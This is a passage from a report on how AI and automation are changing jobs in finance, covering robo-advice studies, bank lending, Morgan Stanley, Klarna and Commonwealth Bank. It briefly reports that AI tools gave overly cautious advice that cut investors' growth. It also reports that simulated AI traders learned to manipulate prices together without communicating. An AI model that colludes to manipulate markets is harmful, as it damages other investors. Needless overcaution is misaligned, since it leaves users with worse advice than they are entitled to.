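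In the model, an investor moves a share x of their savings from a safe account into shares. The shares return R more than the account on average, with variance V, and the manager charges a fee f on the money invested. The investor's anxiety about taking risks with that manager is a. The benefit to the investor is:

x(R − f) − (a/2)x²V

The investor does best by choosing x = (R − f) ÷ (aV), which gives a benefit of (R − f)² ÷ (2aV). A less trusted manager, who charges f′, raises the investor's anxiety from a to a/τ, where τ is between 0 and 1. The benefit is then τ(R − f′)² ÷ (2aV), so the investor stays with the trusted manager as long as R − f is at least √τ × (R − f′).

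If R is 6 per cent, τ is 0.64 and the less trusted manager charges 0.5 per cent, the more trusted manager can charge up to 1.6 per cent and keep the client, even if both would buy the same shares. The client still gains, because in this model someone with no trusted manager buys no shares.

A robo-adviser corresponds to the cheaper, less trusted manager. If people trusted it more and τ rose to 0.9, the most the human adviser could charge would fall to about 0.8 per cent. Advisers would lose income before they lost many clients, and fees from small accounts would soon no longer cover an adviser's time.

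In Gennaioli and colleagues' model, the trusted party need not be a person. They count whole fund companies among the money doctors and list advertising as one source of trust, so customers of a well-known bank might give its software some of the trust that its staff once earned.

### Clients of automated services

In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (2025), Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues studied an American service in which an algorithm chose every client's investments, while a human adviser explained the plan and helped with matters such as tax and debt. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies the firm as Vanguard, a large fund manager. The data cover 2014 to 2018, and the average client was 64 and had about $758,000 in the service.

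New clients got whichever adviser had room, which made the assignment close to random. The researchers ranked advisers by how many of their other clients stayed with the service and compared the top half with the bottom half. After three years, 90.6 per cent of the top advisers' clients were still enrolled, compared with 86.8 per cent of the others'. The choice of adviser made no significant difference to clients' investments or returns, so the gap must come from other parts of the adviser's job.

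Greig and colleagues modelled each client's decision to stay or quit. They estimated that a client would need a one-off payment of 9.6 per cent of their initial wealth, or about $73,000 for the average client, to accept a less effective adviser instead of a more effective one. Most of the benefit came from the continuing experience of having a good adviser, which was worth about 0.3 per cent a year, roughly the fee for the service.

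This is the best estimate of what clients get from a person once software manages the money, but the study compares better human advisers with worse ones and includes no clients without an adviser. The $73,000 also depends on a model that converts a gap of fewer than four clients in a hundred into a very large sum, and most clients of the less effective advisers stayed too.

When a more effective adviser kept clients from leaving, the firm gained about 0.26 cents per dollar invested, or nearly $2,000 on the average account. This gives the firm a good reason to keep its best advisers, but a much weaker one to keep the others.

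In India, an automated advice tool helped mainly investors who held few stocks. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a broker that in July 2015 gave its clients a free tool that calculated a better mix of shares and could place all the trades in one click. Clients who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they owned, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients with more than ten stocks traded more, and so paid more in fees, without improving their average returns.

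The researchers compared the same investors before and after they used the tool. They also compared clients who used it during a promotional call from their adviser with clients who missed such a call, which makes it less likely that the result comes from keener investors choosing to use the tool. The broker's human advisers had access to these clients for years without getting them to diversify their investments. But the broker still needed the advisers to phone clients and persuade them to try the tool, and the typical user tried it only once.

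### What a person adds and what it costs

The evidence is strongest for reassuring clients in a falling market. Clients of Vanguard's better advisers were less likely to quit after losses. Those advisers had met their clients more often in normal times, while the others got in touch more only after prices had fallen, when it was too late to change clients' minds. A firm therefore can't save money by keeping a few advisers on standby for the next crash, because it has to pay for regular conversations in normal years.

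People also help clients to act on advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which a large German savings bank gave customers investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the emotional appeal of having a person involved. If so, a banker may need only a few minutes on each case and could reassure many customers.

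Human advisers' most plausible advantage over AI is understanding a family's circumstances, such as a divorce or the need to plan for a disabled child. It is also the least tested. But advisers do not always tailor their advice to the client. In a survey experiment, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found that professional advisers strongly projected their own portfolios onto their clients, although older and more experienced advisers did so less.

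Advice is also expensive. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* reports a separate fee of 0.30 per cent a year or less for Vanguard's combined service. If someone invests $100,000 for 20 years in an index fund that returns 5 per cent a year, the money grows to about $251,000 with a 0.3 per cent fee. If advice and fund charges cost 2 points a year, it grows to $181,000. In a bank account paying 1 per cent, it grows to $122,000. A client who would otherwise never invest does better with the expensive adviser than with the bank account, and better still with the cheap service, though shares can also fall.

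Advisers' own interests may influence what they recommend. Gennaioli and colleagues cite research in which advisers steered clients towards funds that had recently done well, and another study in which people who relied heavily on advice were more likely to buy products that earned salespeople money. In their model, trust makes this worse, because managers earn more by indulging a client's enthusiasm for fashionable shares than by correcting it. Software can avoid an individual adviser's biases, but a bank could design its chatbot to favour the bank's own products.

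### Taking advice from chatbots

Until recently, people who wanted automated financial advice had to sign up for a service like Vanguard's, but now they can ask a general chatbot. A spring 2026 survey of Americans by Gallup and the advice firm Edward Jones found that, among those who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 18 per cent had used AI tools and 32 per cent had used a professional adviser. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that about half of its respondents used language models for personal financial advice. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them does not show growth.

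People use chatbots for financial advice without trusting them much. According to *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026), about 8 in 10 American adults have at least some confidence in financial advisers, while about 3 in 10 have some in AI. Only 3 per cent trust AI "a great deal". Trust alone does not explain where people go for advice, since they did not use advisers far more than chatbots. Most people did their own research online, which is free.

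Concerns about trust do not seem to stop people from acting on financial advice from AI. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of Canadian AI users have used AI for financial advice, and 73 per cent of those acted on it. Acting on it could mean anything from cancelling a subscription to moving a pension.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) tested what people like about human advice. The researchers showed 285 American adults advice on eight hypothetical financial decisions, written in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. They kept the recommendation the same and varied the style and the source label independently. People preferred the expert's style even without a label. Participants had no money at stake, but the result casts some doubt on the view that customers want a person, because a chatbot can write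 in an expert's style.

*AI Financial Advice* finds that the advice chatbots give varies with the user's gender, financial knowledge and experience of AI. Some of this variation comes from what people write, and some from the model, which answered otherwise identical prompts differently for different groups. The researchers expect users' questions to keep limiting the quality of the advice even as models improve. A good adviser asks about the debt or the sick parent that the client forgot to mention. A chatbot can ask too, so human advisers may keep this advantage only until developers build models that routinely do.

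A study co-written by Baeckström and reported by King's College London also found that most of the AI tools tested were too cautious, which reduced investors' long-term growth without giving them much extra protection. The researchers recommend that AI write the first draft and a qualified professional challenge it. This would redesign the professional's job, but it could also reduce the number of professionals needed, because each can serve more clients by reviewing drafts than by writing them.

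### When a branch closes

A small company that wants a loan has more to lose than an investor who prefers talking to a person. In *Are Credit Markets Still Local?*, Nguyen (2019) measured how lending changed after American banks closed branches in the 2000s. Because banks tend to close branches in declining areas, where lending would have fallen anyway, Nguyen used closures that followed mergers, when the new bank had two branches near each other.

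New lending to small businesses near a closed branch fell by $453,000 a year, almost 10 per cent of the initial $4.7 million, and stayed lower for up to six years. The effect faded within six miles, which suggests that lenders lost something local. An earlier version of the research found that mortgage lending also fell, but only temporarily, according to the World Economic Forum (2016). This fits the idea that small-business lending relies more on soft information. A mortgage lender can use a credit score and a house valuation, but a loan to a new restaurant may depend on an officer who knows the owner.

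Nguyen's study is about distance and lost relationships, not AI. Banks closed these branches to save money after a merger and did not replace the loan officers with software that could read a company's accounts. Brookings' *How states can incentivize local investing to find new capital* (2026) still cites this kind of evidence, although the closures it describes ended in 2012. Today, an online lender might lend to some of the borrowers who lose a branch. NCRC's *Relationships Matter* finds that large banks' business lending in cities is still concentrated in counties where they have branches, but banks also put branches where businesses already are.

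### When software processes the loan

Other borrowers did better with fewer people involved. In 2020 the American government launched the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent more than $800 billion through private lenders to help small firms survive the pandemic. The government set each loan's size as a fixed share of the firm's payroll and guaranteed it in full, so lenders had no reason to worry about default. But they had far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve.

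Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated the race of 4.2 million borrowers from owners' names and locations. Fintechs, which are highly automated online lenders, made 17.4 per cent of the loans but 53.6 per cent of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5 per cent of fintechs' loans and 3.3 per cent of small banks' loans.

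Fintechs and small banks differ in many ways besides automation, so the more convincing evidence comes from small banks that handed their loan processing to a software company during the programme. After the switch, the share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points more than at similar banks, from a starting level of 4.4 per cent.

Howell and colleagues also used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had sent to lenders almost at random. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 12 per cent less likely than similar firms to get a loan. At fintechs there was no gap. Black-owned firms sent to conventional lenders were also 16 per cent more likely to end up with no loan from anyone, so they were not just delayed.

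Cheaper processing made small loans worthwhile, and online lenders could reach places without branches. These advantages explain much, but not all, of the difference between lenders. The difference was larger in places with more racial hostility, which Howell and colleagues measured using internet searches, tests of bias and other indicators. They conclude that software also removed some discrimination by staff.

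That conclusion covers the processing of applications, such as checking payroll records, but not models that predict who will repay, which can learn patterns that disadvantage the same borrowers. One of the researchers works for a company that sells document software to lenders. In the Federal Reserve's 2020 survey of small businesses, racial gaps in loan approval were about as large at fintechs as at banks on average. Automated lenders may have offered less help to owners who found the application confusing.

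The borrowers in Nguyen's study lost a loan officer who knew them, while those in Howell's gained because an officer who did not know them, or was prejudiced against them, no longer decided who came first. Both can happen in the same town when a bank closes a branch and moves its lending online. An established shopkeeper may lose a loan that depended on a good reputation, and a newer business may get its first one. A bank that wants to help both could automate the processing for everyone and pay a few officers to visit firms with limited records, where human discretion helped in the trade-credit experiment.

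### Older customers, cash and digital skill

Morga reports that among Americans who sought financial guidance, about a quarter of Gen Z and millennials used AI, compared with 16 per cent of Gen X and 7 per cent of baby boomers. Older people were more likely to go to a professional. They also tend to have more savings, so banks have a commercial reason to keep advisers for them.

Customers who depend on cash are less profitable. Colson's *Super ATMs* (Atlanta Fed) reports that the number of Americans living in "banking deserts", areas with little access to a branch, rose from 11.5 million in 2019 to 12.3 million in 2023. They are mostly in rural and poor urban areas. Van Leuven (2023) considers the word "desert" misleading because most people have a bank nearby, and prefers to rank places by how well banks serve them.

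Where access to banking is poor, machines may improve it without additional staff. Some British banks are testing machines that accept business deposits, pay bills and manage PINs at any hour. A market trader depositing coins may prefer such a machine to a counter that closes at four. Customers who cannot read the screen, are afraid of the machine or have just lost money to a fraudster still need a person.

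Evidence from India gives reason to doubt that software will bring finance to everyone. A broker's investment tool there helped its least diversified clients, but all of them already had brokerage accounts. The clients who adopted it had more money invested and logged in more often than those who did not. The tool did nothing for Indians without an account, who would first need a phone, identity papers and some spare income.

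### How many jobs customers could sustain

Automated advisers had few staff before generative AI. At the end of 2017, Betterment, the largest of the new American robo-advisers, had about 306,000 customers, with an average of $39,000 each, and no more than 200 employees, according to D'Acunto and colleagues. That is at least 1,500 customers per employee. That year it also began letting customers text a human adviser and get an answer within about a day, Quartz reported. Many customers wanted some human contact, and the company could provide it without hiring many people.

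Lower fees could bring human advisers new clients. InvestmentNews' *Amid volatility, Americans stay optimistic* reports that 46 per cent of people without an adviser cited cost as a reason. In Gallup's survey, 32 of every 100 people who sought guidance used an adviser and 68 did not. If cost deterred 46 per cent of those 68, there would be 31 potential clients for every 32 existing ones.

The table applies this to a firm whose 100 advisers now spend a hypothetical 15 hours a year on each client. It shows how many advisers the firm would need as AI takes over more of the paperwork and analysis.

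| Hours per client after automation | Advisers needed, no new clients | Advisers needed if everyone put off by cost signs up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 132 |
| 7.5 | 50 | 99 |
| 6 | 40 | 79 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 |

The last column is very generous. It combines two surveys with different questions, and it assumes that nobody put off by cost would choose a chatbot instead. Even so, the number of advisers will fall unless each client still takes at least half as much adviser time as now. Clients who want regular conversations will limit how far that time can fall, so trust probably protects advisers better than any other group in finance.

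Access protects fewer jobs. If a bank recovered all the lending that Nguyen found was lost after a branch closure, it would make an extra $453,000 of loans a year. If borrowers repaid evenly over five years and the bank earned 4 per cent on the balance after its own borrowing costs, it would have about $1.1 million outstanding and earn about $45,000 a year before defaults. That is less than the median pay of about $52,000 for the relationship bankers who have replaced many tellers. The local economy may lose much more than the bank does, which is an argument for a public subsidy, but a bank considering only its own accounts would not hire someone to recover the lending.

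Giving the 12.3 million people in banking deserts the national average number of tellers per person would take about 12,000 tellers, far fewer than the roughly 44,000 teller jobs the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to disappear by 2035.

The preference for human advisers has looked stable among people who already pay for one. In a Vanguard survey, more than 90 per cent of clients with a human adviser said they would not consider switching to a digital service, while 88 per cent of robo-advised clients would consider switching to a person. But Vanguard sells both kinds of advice, and it surveyed these 1,518 investors, who had at least $100,000 each, in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). We cannot tell from Gallup's polls whether attitudes have changed since, because the 2025 and 2026 figures are not comparable. In April 2025, 41 per cent of American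 adults said they used financial advisers (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). The 32 per cent in 2026 is a share of people who had recently sought guidance, and they were asked a different question.

Only 14 per cent of Gen Z adults who sought guidance used an adviser, and cost is a large part of the reason. They may turn to advisers when they have more to invest, but the move from tellers to banking apps suggests that this is not certain. Routine questions about budgeting, mortgages and index funds will probably go to chatbots in the same way. Demand for human advisers should last longest among wealthy and older clients, and after a bereavement or a fraud. None of the studies of chatbot advice followed investors through a long fall in the market, when Vanguard's better advisers did the most to keep their clients from quitting.

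## What banks and insurers report about AI in use

The number of advisers a firm needs depends partly on how much work software can take over for each client. Morgan Stanley, an American bank with about 15,000 wealth advisers, has described this in more detail than most firms. In 2023, according to Sisodia, it gave them an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that searches the bank's own research and links each answer to its source document. The bank next automated the writing up of client meetings.

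### A client meeting at Morgan Stanley

In June 2024, Morgan Stanley (2024) announced Debrief, an OpenAI-powered tool that takes notes in client meetings. Advisers or junior employees had taken these notes by hand, according to Jeff McMillan, the bank's head of firmwide AI, in a CNBC report carried by NBC Bay Area. The table follows one meeting on Zoom, on the assumption that the people who took the notes also wrote the email and updated the client's record.

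| Step | Before Debrief | With Debrief |
|---|---|---|
| Get consent to the recording | Not needed | Adviser asks the client |
| Discuss the client's money | Adviser | Adviser |
| Take notes | Adviser or junior employee | Software |
| Summarise and list what to do next | Adviser or junior employee | Software drafts, adviser checks |
| Write a follow-up email | Adviser or junior employee | Software drafts, adviser edits and decides whether to send |
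| File a note in the client's record | Adviser or junior employee | Software |
| Carry out what was agreed | Adviser and support staff | Adviser and support staff |

The adviser still talks with the client and gains two small tasks, asking for consent and checking the drafts. The steps that moved to software are consecutive, the pattern that Demirer and colleagues found suits AI best. The bank had to connect those steps. According to Celent (2025), which gave Debrief an award, the project linked the bank's internal systems to OpenAI's models, Zoom and Salesforce, which holds the client records.

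Morgan Stanley's advisers hold about a million Zoom calls a year, and one adviser in the pilot estimated that Debrief saved 30 minutes of work per meeting. HR Grapevine (2024) multiplied these to get 500,000 hours a year. That equals the hours of roughly 280 full-time jobs, but only 33 hours a year for each of the 15,000 advisers, or about 40 minutes a week.

The pilot adviser's estimate may not apply to everyone. Don Whitehead, a Houston adviser who had used Debrief, said he held four to six meetings a day, while the average adviser has little more than one Zoom call a week. Debrief could save someone like Whitehead two hours a day or more if it covered all his meetings, but the 2024 version worked only on Zoom. The bank hoped to extend it to meetings in person. Some of the time saved was junior employees' time, so not all of it gives advisers more time for clients.

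In June 2026 Vince Lumia, a senior executive in Morgan Stanley's wealth division, suggested that AI might let advisers triple their client loads (Shaw, 2026, *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia*). He also acknowledged that AI could one day be the main source of advice for "mass affluent" clients, who have substantial savings but are not rich. To serve three times as many clients in the same hours, an adviser has to spend two-thirds less time on each. Saving 40 minutes in a 40-hour week frees less than 2 per cent of an adviser's time. Tripling client loads would require AI to do far more than write up meetings, including much of the analysis and some of the contact with clients.

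### Customer questions at Bank of America

Bank of America launched Erica, the assistant in its mobile app, in 2018. Erica mostly chooses from prepared answers instead of composing new ones. Customers use it to find a transaction, check a balance or learn how to replace a card. The bank reported more than three billion interactions by 2025.

That number does not measure jobs replaced, because many people who ask Erica for a balance would otherwise have looked at another screen in the app, and only some would have phoned. The questions that move from the call centre to Erica are routine. Sisodia expects staff to be left with complaints, complex products and emotionally sensitive decisions, so the average call should get longer and harder even as the number of calls falls.

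The bank's figures for its internal version are more useful. More than 90 per cent of employees use it, and the bank has reported that calls to its IT help desk fell by more than half. Fewer calls mean less work reaching staff, which was also the best early sign in the case of bank tellers. The figures don't show whether the help desk lost people or gave them harder problems. The remaining calls are probably longer than the ones that disappeared, so the work probably fell by a smaller share than the number of calls.

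### Assistants for everyone, and agents with a job

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, released LLM Suite in 2024 to give its staff a controlled way to use language models for drafting and generating ideas. Within eight months, 200,000 users had signed up. In 2025, Goldman Sachs gave its whole firm a similar assistant that summarises documents, writes first drafts and analyses data. Its programmers also have coding assistants. These tools retrieve and transform material, which are the lower layers of finance work in Sisodia's scheme. Employees decide when to use them and what to do with the results.

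The number of people signed up for AI tools is a poor measure of how much work has changed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms in all industries. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

AI agents change jobs more directly because they can be given tasks of their own. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported in July 2026 that big American banks were giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. BNY, which holds and settles securities for other institutions, calls its agents "digital employees". According to *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient* (Toulon, 2026), they have names, defined roles and limits on which systems they can enter.

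One of the tasks BNY has given its AI agents is validating payment instructions, which means checking that the name and destination are correct before the money leaves. An operations employee used to do the first check. Now an agent does it, and the employee corrects and trains the agent. Sarthak Pattanaik, BNY's chief data and AI officer, described the employee's new role as "the trainer or the nurturer of the digital employee".

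This is a clear case of job redesign, and Toulon points out that people who were never senior are becoming supervisors. But training an agent is partly a temporary task. If the corrections work, the agent needs fewer each month, and a person who once corrected one agent can supervise several. In 2025, JPMorgan expected headcount in its consumer bank's operations to fall by about 10 per cent over five years, and Marianne Lake, the executive who gave the figure, called it conservative.

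Banks have been much slower to let AI decide what to buy and sell. JPMorgan, Goldman and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow it, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. One reason is that many programs acting on similar signals could make market swings worse. Wharton School researchers also found in simulations that AI traders could end up manipulating prices together without communicating. These concerns about markets are not reasons to keep a person checking the address on a payment.

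### Documents and compliance checks

JPMorgan automated some document review long before generative AI. Its 2016 annual report described software that extracted 150 details from each of 12,000 commercial credit agreements a year. The software took seconds, and the bank estimated that manual review would have taken up to 360,000 hours.

The 360,000 hours come to 30 hours per agreement, or the work of about 200 people. JPMorgan had about 243,000 employees at the time and about 317,000 at the end of 2024, so the saving is too small to show in its total headcount. Staff may never have spent that long on these contracts. Lawyers and loan officers may have looked up only the few details they needed, and the software then made it practical to extract the other hundred or so. In that case the bank gained information but saved much less labour than the figure implies.

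Compliance staff also vet new clients. They collect identity documents, work out who owns a company, compare names with sanctions lists, request anything missing and decide whether the bank can accept the client. In February 2026 Goldman disclosed that it was developing agents with Anthropic to do this work and to account for trades. An agent can do most of the collecting and comparing, while a compliance officer still makes the decision. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, told CNBC that it was too early to expect job losses from the project.

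In fraud and money-laundering checks, software has scored transactions for years, and people investigate the ones it flags. Sisodia lists the tasks this adds, including setting alert thresholds, watching for models that become less accurate as criminals change their methods, and defending decisions to regulators. Better software produces fewer false alarms, so a bank could employ fewer investigators, or lower the threshold and have the same people look at suspicious payments it used to ignore. A press release announcing fewer false alarms would not show which the bank had done.

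### Insurance claims

Allianz, the German insurer, has described one of the most complete examples of automated claims handling. In 2025 its Australian business introduced a system for claims of less than A$500 for food spoiled when a storm cuts off the electricity. These claims arrive in large numbers after a storm, when staff are busy with damaged houses. A claims handler used to read the form, check that the policy covered spoiled food, confirm the bad weather, look for signs of fraud and work out the payment. Seven AI agents now carry out these steps and prepare a record for later audit. A claims professional reviews the result and decides whether to pay.

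Allianz reported an 80 per cent reduction in the time to settle such a claim, from several days to hours. That time includes the customer's whole wait, most of which was probably spent in a queue. If a claim sat untouched for three days and then took 20 minutes to handle, nearly all the improvement would come from clearing the queue, and the labour saved would be at most 20 minutes. That could still be a large part of the work on these claims, since the handler now mainly approves them.

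Some insurers have removed that last step as well. Lemonade, an American company that sells mostly through its app, has reported that software settles about 55 per cent of its claims without an employee. That share helps show whether claims are going the way of teller transactions, but it overstates the work saved because software takes the easiest claims. If those would have taken a person 10 minutes each and the rest take an hour, the 55 per cent would account for only 17 per cent of the work. Lemonade also handles many small claims from tenants and pet owners, so an insurer of factories or lorries would find a similar share harder to reach.

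Allstate, a much larger American insurer, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that AI models were writing nearly all its emails to claimants and that staff checked them before sending. Adjusters still inspect and negotiate.

The consulting firm Bain surveyed 160 property and casualty insurers, which cover things such as homes, cars and liability. It found that 78 per cent had adopted generative AI but only 4 per cent had scaled it up meaningfully across claims, according to Risk & Insurance's *Generative AI in Insurance Claims Faces a Scale Problem* (2025). The insurers used it mostly for separate tasks, such as detecting fraud, summarising documents and communicating with customers. The main obstacles they reported were data security, a lack of expertise and worries about accuracy.

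Bain reported that insurers that redesigned the whole process around AI raised productivity by 35 per cent and halved the time to process home insurance claims. At that rate, 74 staff could handle the claims that previously took 100. But the result comes from only about six insurers (4 per cent of 160), and firms that reorganise everything probably differ from the rest in other ways. Bain also advises insurers on such projects. Its productivity figure combines the gains from AI and from reorganising the work, and at Cabot Bank the gain from reorganising was larger.

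Only 27 per cent of the insurers were pursuing a complete redesign of claims, and at most insurers in late 2025, AI had hardly begun to affect claims work. Current employment in claims departments may therefore be poor evidence of what AI does to jobs.

### How much autonomy firms allow

The best surveys of AI use in finance come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which have run them in Britain about every two years. The table compares the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) with the October 2026 edition, as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

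| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that are generative | 17% | 56% |
| Share of AI systems in operations and IT | 22% | 31% |
| Share of AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |

The regulators warn against close comparisons because the respondents and the scope changed. The 2024 figure for generative AI also covers "foundation models", a similar but not identical category. But a rise from 17 to 56 per cent is too large to come from the change in definition alone.

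Both surveys also put full or broad autonomy at 2 per cent, but the figures measure different things, so they don't show that nothing changed. In 2024, 2 per cent of AI *uses* made decisions entirely on their own. In 2026, 2 per cent of *firms*, or about two of the 105 that answered the questions about agents, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

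By then, 80 per cent of the 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14 per cent planned to within a year. Most used them to support a person's decision, but 46 per cent had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22 per cent had some that needed a person's approval only for certain actions. Sixteen per cent of firms used agents that communicated automatically with customers, or 34 per cent including those with plans to. No more than 9 per cent expected to let agents make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers by the end of the following year.

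In June 2026, a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This seems to contradict the British results, but the two surveys probably use different definitions of autonomy. If the term includes acting within fixed rules, the British results look similar to the Alliance's. Autonomy within fixed rules may also matter more for jobs, because an agent that can update 10,000 records that way replaces more clerical work than one with broad discretion over a few large decisions.

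The British survey also bears on a common claim about job redesign, that people will move from doing the work to checking the machine. Of the firms that answered in full, 94 per cent had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Only 24 per cent said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Firms have written rules for checking AI faster than they have assigned people to do the checking. Regulators may force them to do more, which would create work, but for now new checking jobs look scarcer than advocates of redesign suggest.

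In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives on average expected productivity to rise by 1.4 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent. These answers cover all industries, and executives can easily miss gains of 20 minutes here and there. The answers are also hard to reconcile with the savings reported in press releases.

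A bank knows which tasks it has given to software, so its account of those tasks is usually reliable. To measure how the software affected productivity, it would need to compare similar teams with and without the software, as researchers did in the trials at ANZ and Alibaba. Most companies instead report one pilot user's estimate, a count of interactions or a before-and-after figure for their most successful project.

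### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna's own statements do not support Brookings's account that the company laid off 700 employees because of automation, then rehired for redesigned jobs that require oversight and judgement. Klarna has nonetheless become the standard example of a finance company that replaced people with AI and regretted it.

Klarna laid off about 700 people, a tenth of its staff, in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It blamed inflation, the war in Ukraine and a likely recession. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. The company told *Fast Company* that the two figures were unrelated.

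In its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. If each chat had taken 11 minutes of one person's undivided attention, the work would have required about 2,600 agents, not Klarna's figure of 700. Klarna must have assumed that agents handle several chats at once or that many chats need little work. Either is reasonable, since Alibaba's agents handle two or three at a time. So the 700 is an estimate that depends on assumptions, not a count of people who lost their jobs.

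Most of the people who had answered those chats worked for large outside contractors that Klarna hired for customer service. When Klarna needed fewer agents, the contractors had to move people to other clients or let them go. Klarna's headcount never included these jobs, so it doesn't show their loss. Any study of AI and jobs based on banks' own payrolls will miss these kinds of cuts.

Klarna reversed course in May 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost in organising customer service and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna began a pilot with two agents who worked remotely on flexible hours, and it hoped to recruit students and people in rural areas.

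The people Klarna hired talked to customers, which is work it had automated, whereas Brookings describes hybrid teams that supervise and retrain the AI. The episode is evidence that some customers want to talk to a person and that Klarna had automated too much, but it is weak evidence that automation creates new kinds of jobs. There is also no sign that Klarna rehired the 700 people it laid off in 2022.

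Klarna did not reduce its use of AI either. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). That is about $70,000 per agent, which is high for outsourced customer service if the savings came from a single year. Some of the increase in the assistant's workload probably came from Klarna having more customers.

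Klarna also attributes its wider efficiency to AI. Between the third quarter of 2022 and the same quarter of 2025, its revenue rose 108 per cent while operating expenses rose 2 per cent, and revenue per employee tripled, according to Payment Expert's *Klarna posts record sales but slips back into loss* (2025). Replacing contractors' staff with AI could help hold down expenses but would not raise revenue per employee, because those workers were not Klarna employees. Revenue per employee rose because Klarna more than doubled its revenue with about 30 per cent fewer staff. The company has said it reduced its workforce mainly by freezing hiring and not replacing people who left.

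In November 2026 Klarna opened another AI assistant, for shopping, bookings and returns, to a small group of early users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*. Klarna now says that AI handles most of its customer service and that customers who ask can reach a person. That leaves far fewer people working in customer service, even after the reversal.

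### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told 45 call-centre staff that their jobs were redundant, but it later had to withdraw all the cuts. The bank had introduced a voice bot to answer customers' calls and reported that the bot had reduced the number reaching staff by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. It argued that call volumes were rising. The bank had been offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised, admitting that it had not properly considered everything relevant to the business and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to others in the bank or leave.

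The bank's own figure should have raised doubts, because even if the bot did cut 2,000 calls a week, that could account for only a fraction of the 45 job cuts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours, so each call would have had to take 51 minutes for the bot to free that much time. At ten minutes a call, including the notes afterwards, the bot would have saved about 330 hours a week, or fewer than nine jobs. Some of the 45 may have done other work, and the bank may have expected the bot to improve.

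One of the 45, who had worked at the bank for 25 years, later said publicly that she had helped to write and test answers for its chatbot. This work was part of the job the bank tried to abolish, and BNY's trainers also risk having their jobs abolished.

The union could challenge the decision because the bank had to declare specific jobs redundant. If it had stopped replacing people who left, as Cabot Bank and the insurers of the 1960s did, nobody would have had a decision to contest. Reversals like this one are therefore more likely to become public than mistakes made through attrition. Other employers seem to be reversing cuts too. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that employers are finding they still need human judgement in many roles.

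Commonwealth Bank has since tried to plan more carefully. According to Neely (2026), in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task*, the bank has broken down every job into tasks and skills, and a career platform shows employees which related jobs they could move into. More than 34,000 employees use the platform, and the bank is spending about $90 million on the programme over three years. Neely, a consultant, thinks this is the right way to plan but that staff can reasonably be nervous when their employer can see which of their tasks are exposed to AI.

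A bank can use a map of tasks to redesign jobs or to find jobs it no longer needs. Such a map would not have prevented the call centre mistake, because the bank had misjudged how many calls were still coming in. In July 2026 the bank was preparing to extend an AI agent, which directs customers to the right support, beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The same month it announced that it would cut 176 technology and engineering jobs, and it denied that they were moving overseas.

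## Announced cuts, headcounts and hiring

Commonwealth Bank's cut of 176 technology jobs is small compared with the cuts other banks and insurers have planned. The table lists the main plans that firms announced or news agencies reported between 2025 and October 2026, plus an older Citigroup programme that runs until the end of 2026. A dash means no detail is given.

| Employer | Size of cut | Period | Jobs affected | Method | Reason given |
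|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, October 2026 | About 5,000 (5%) | 2026 | Mostly support functions, including developers | Job cuts, 1,000 already made | Simpler processes, new technology, AI |
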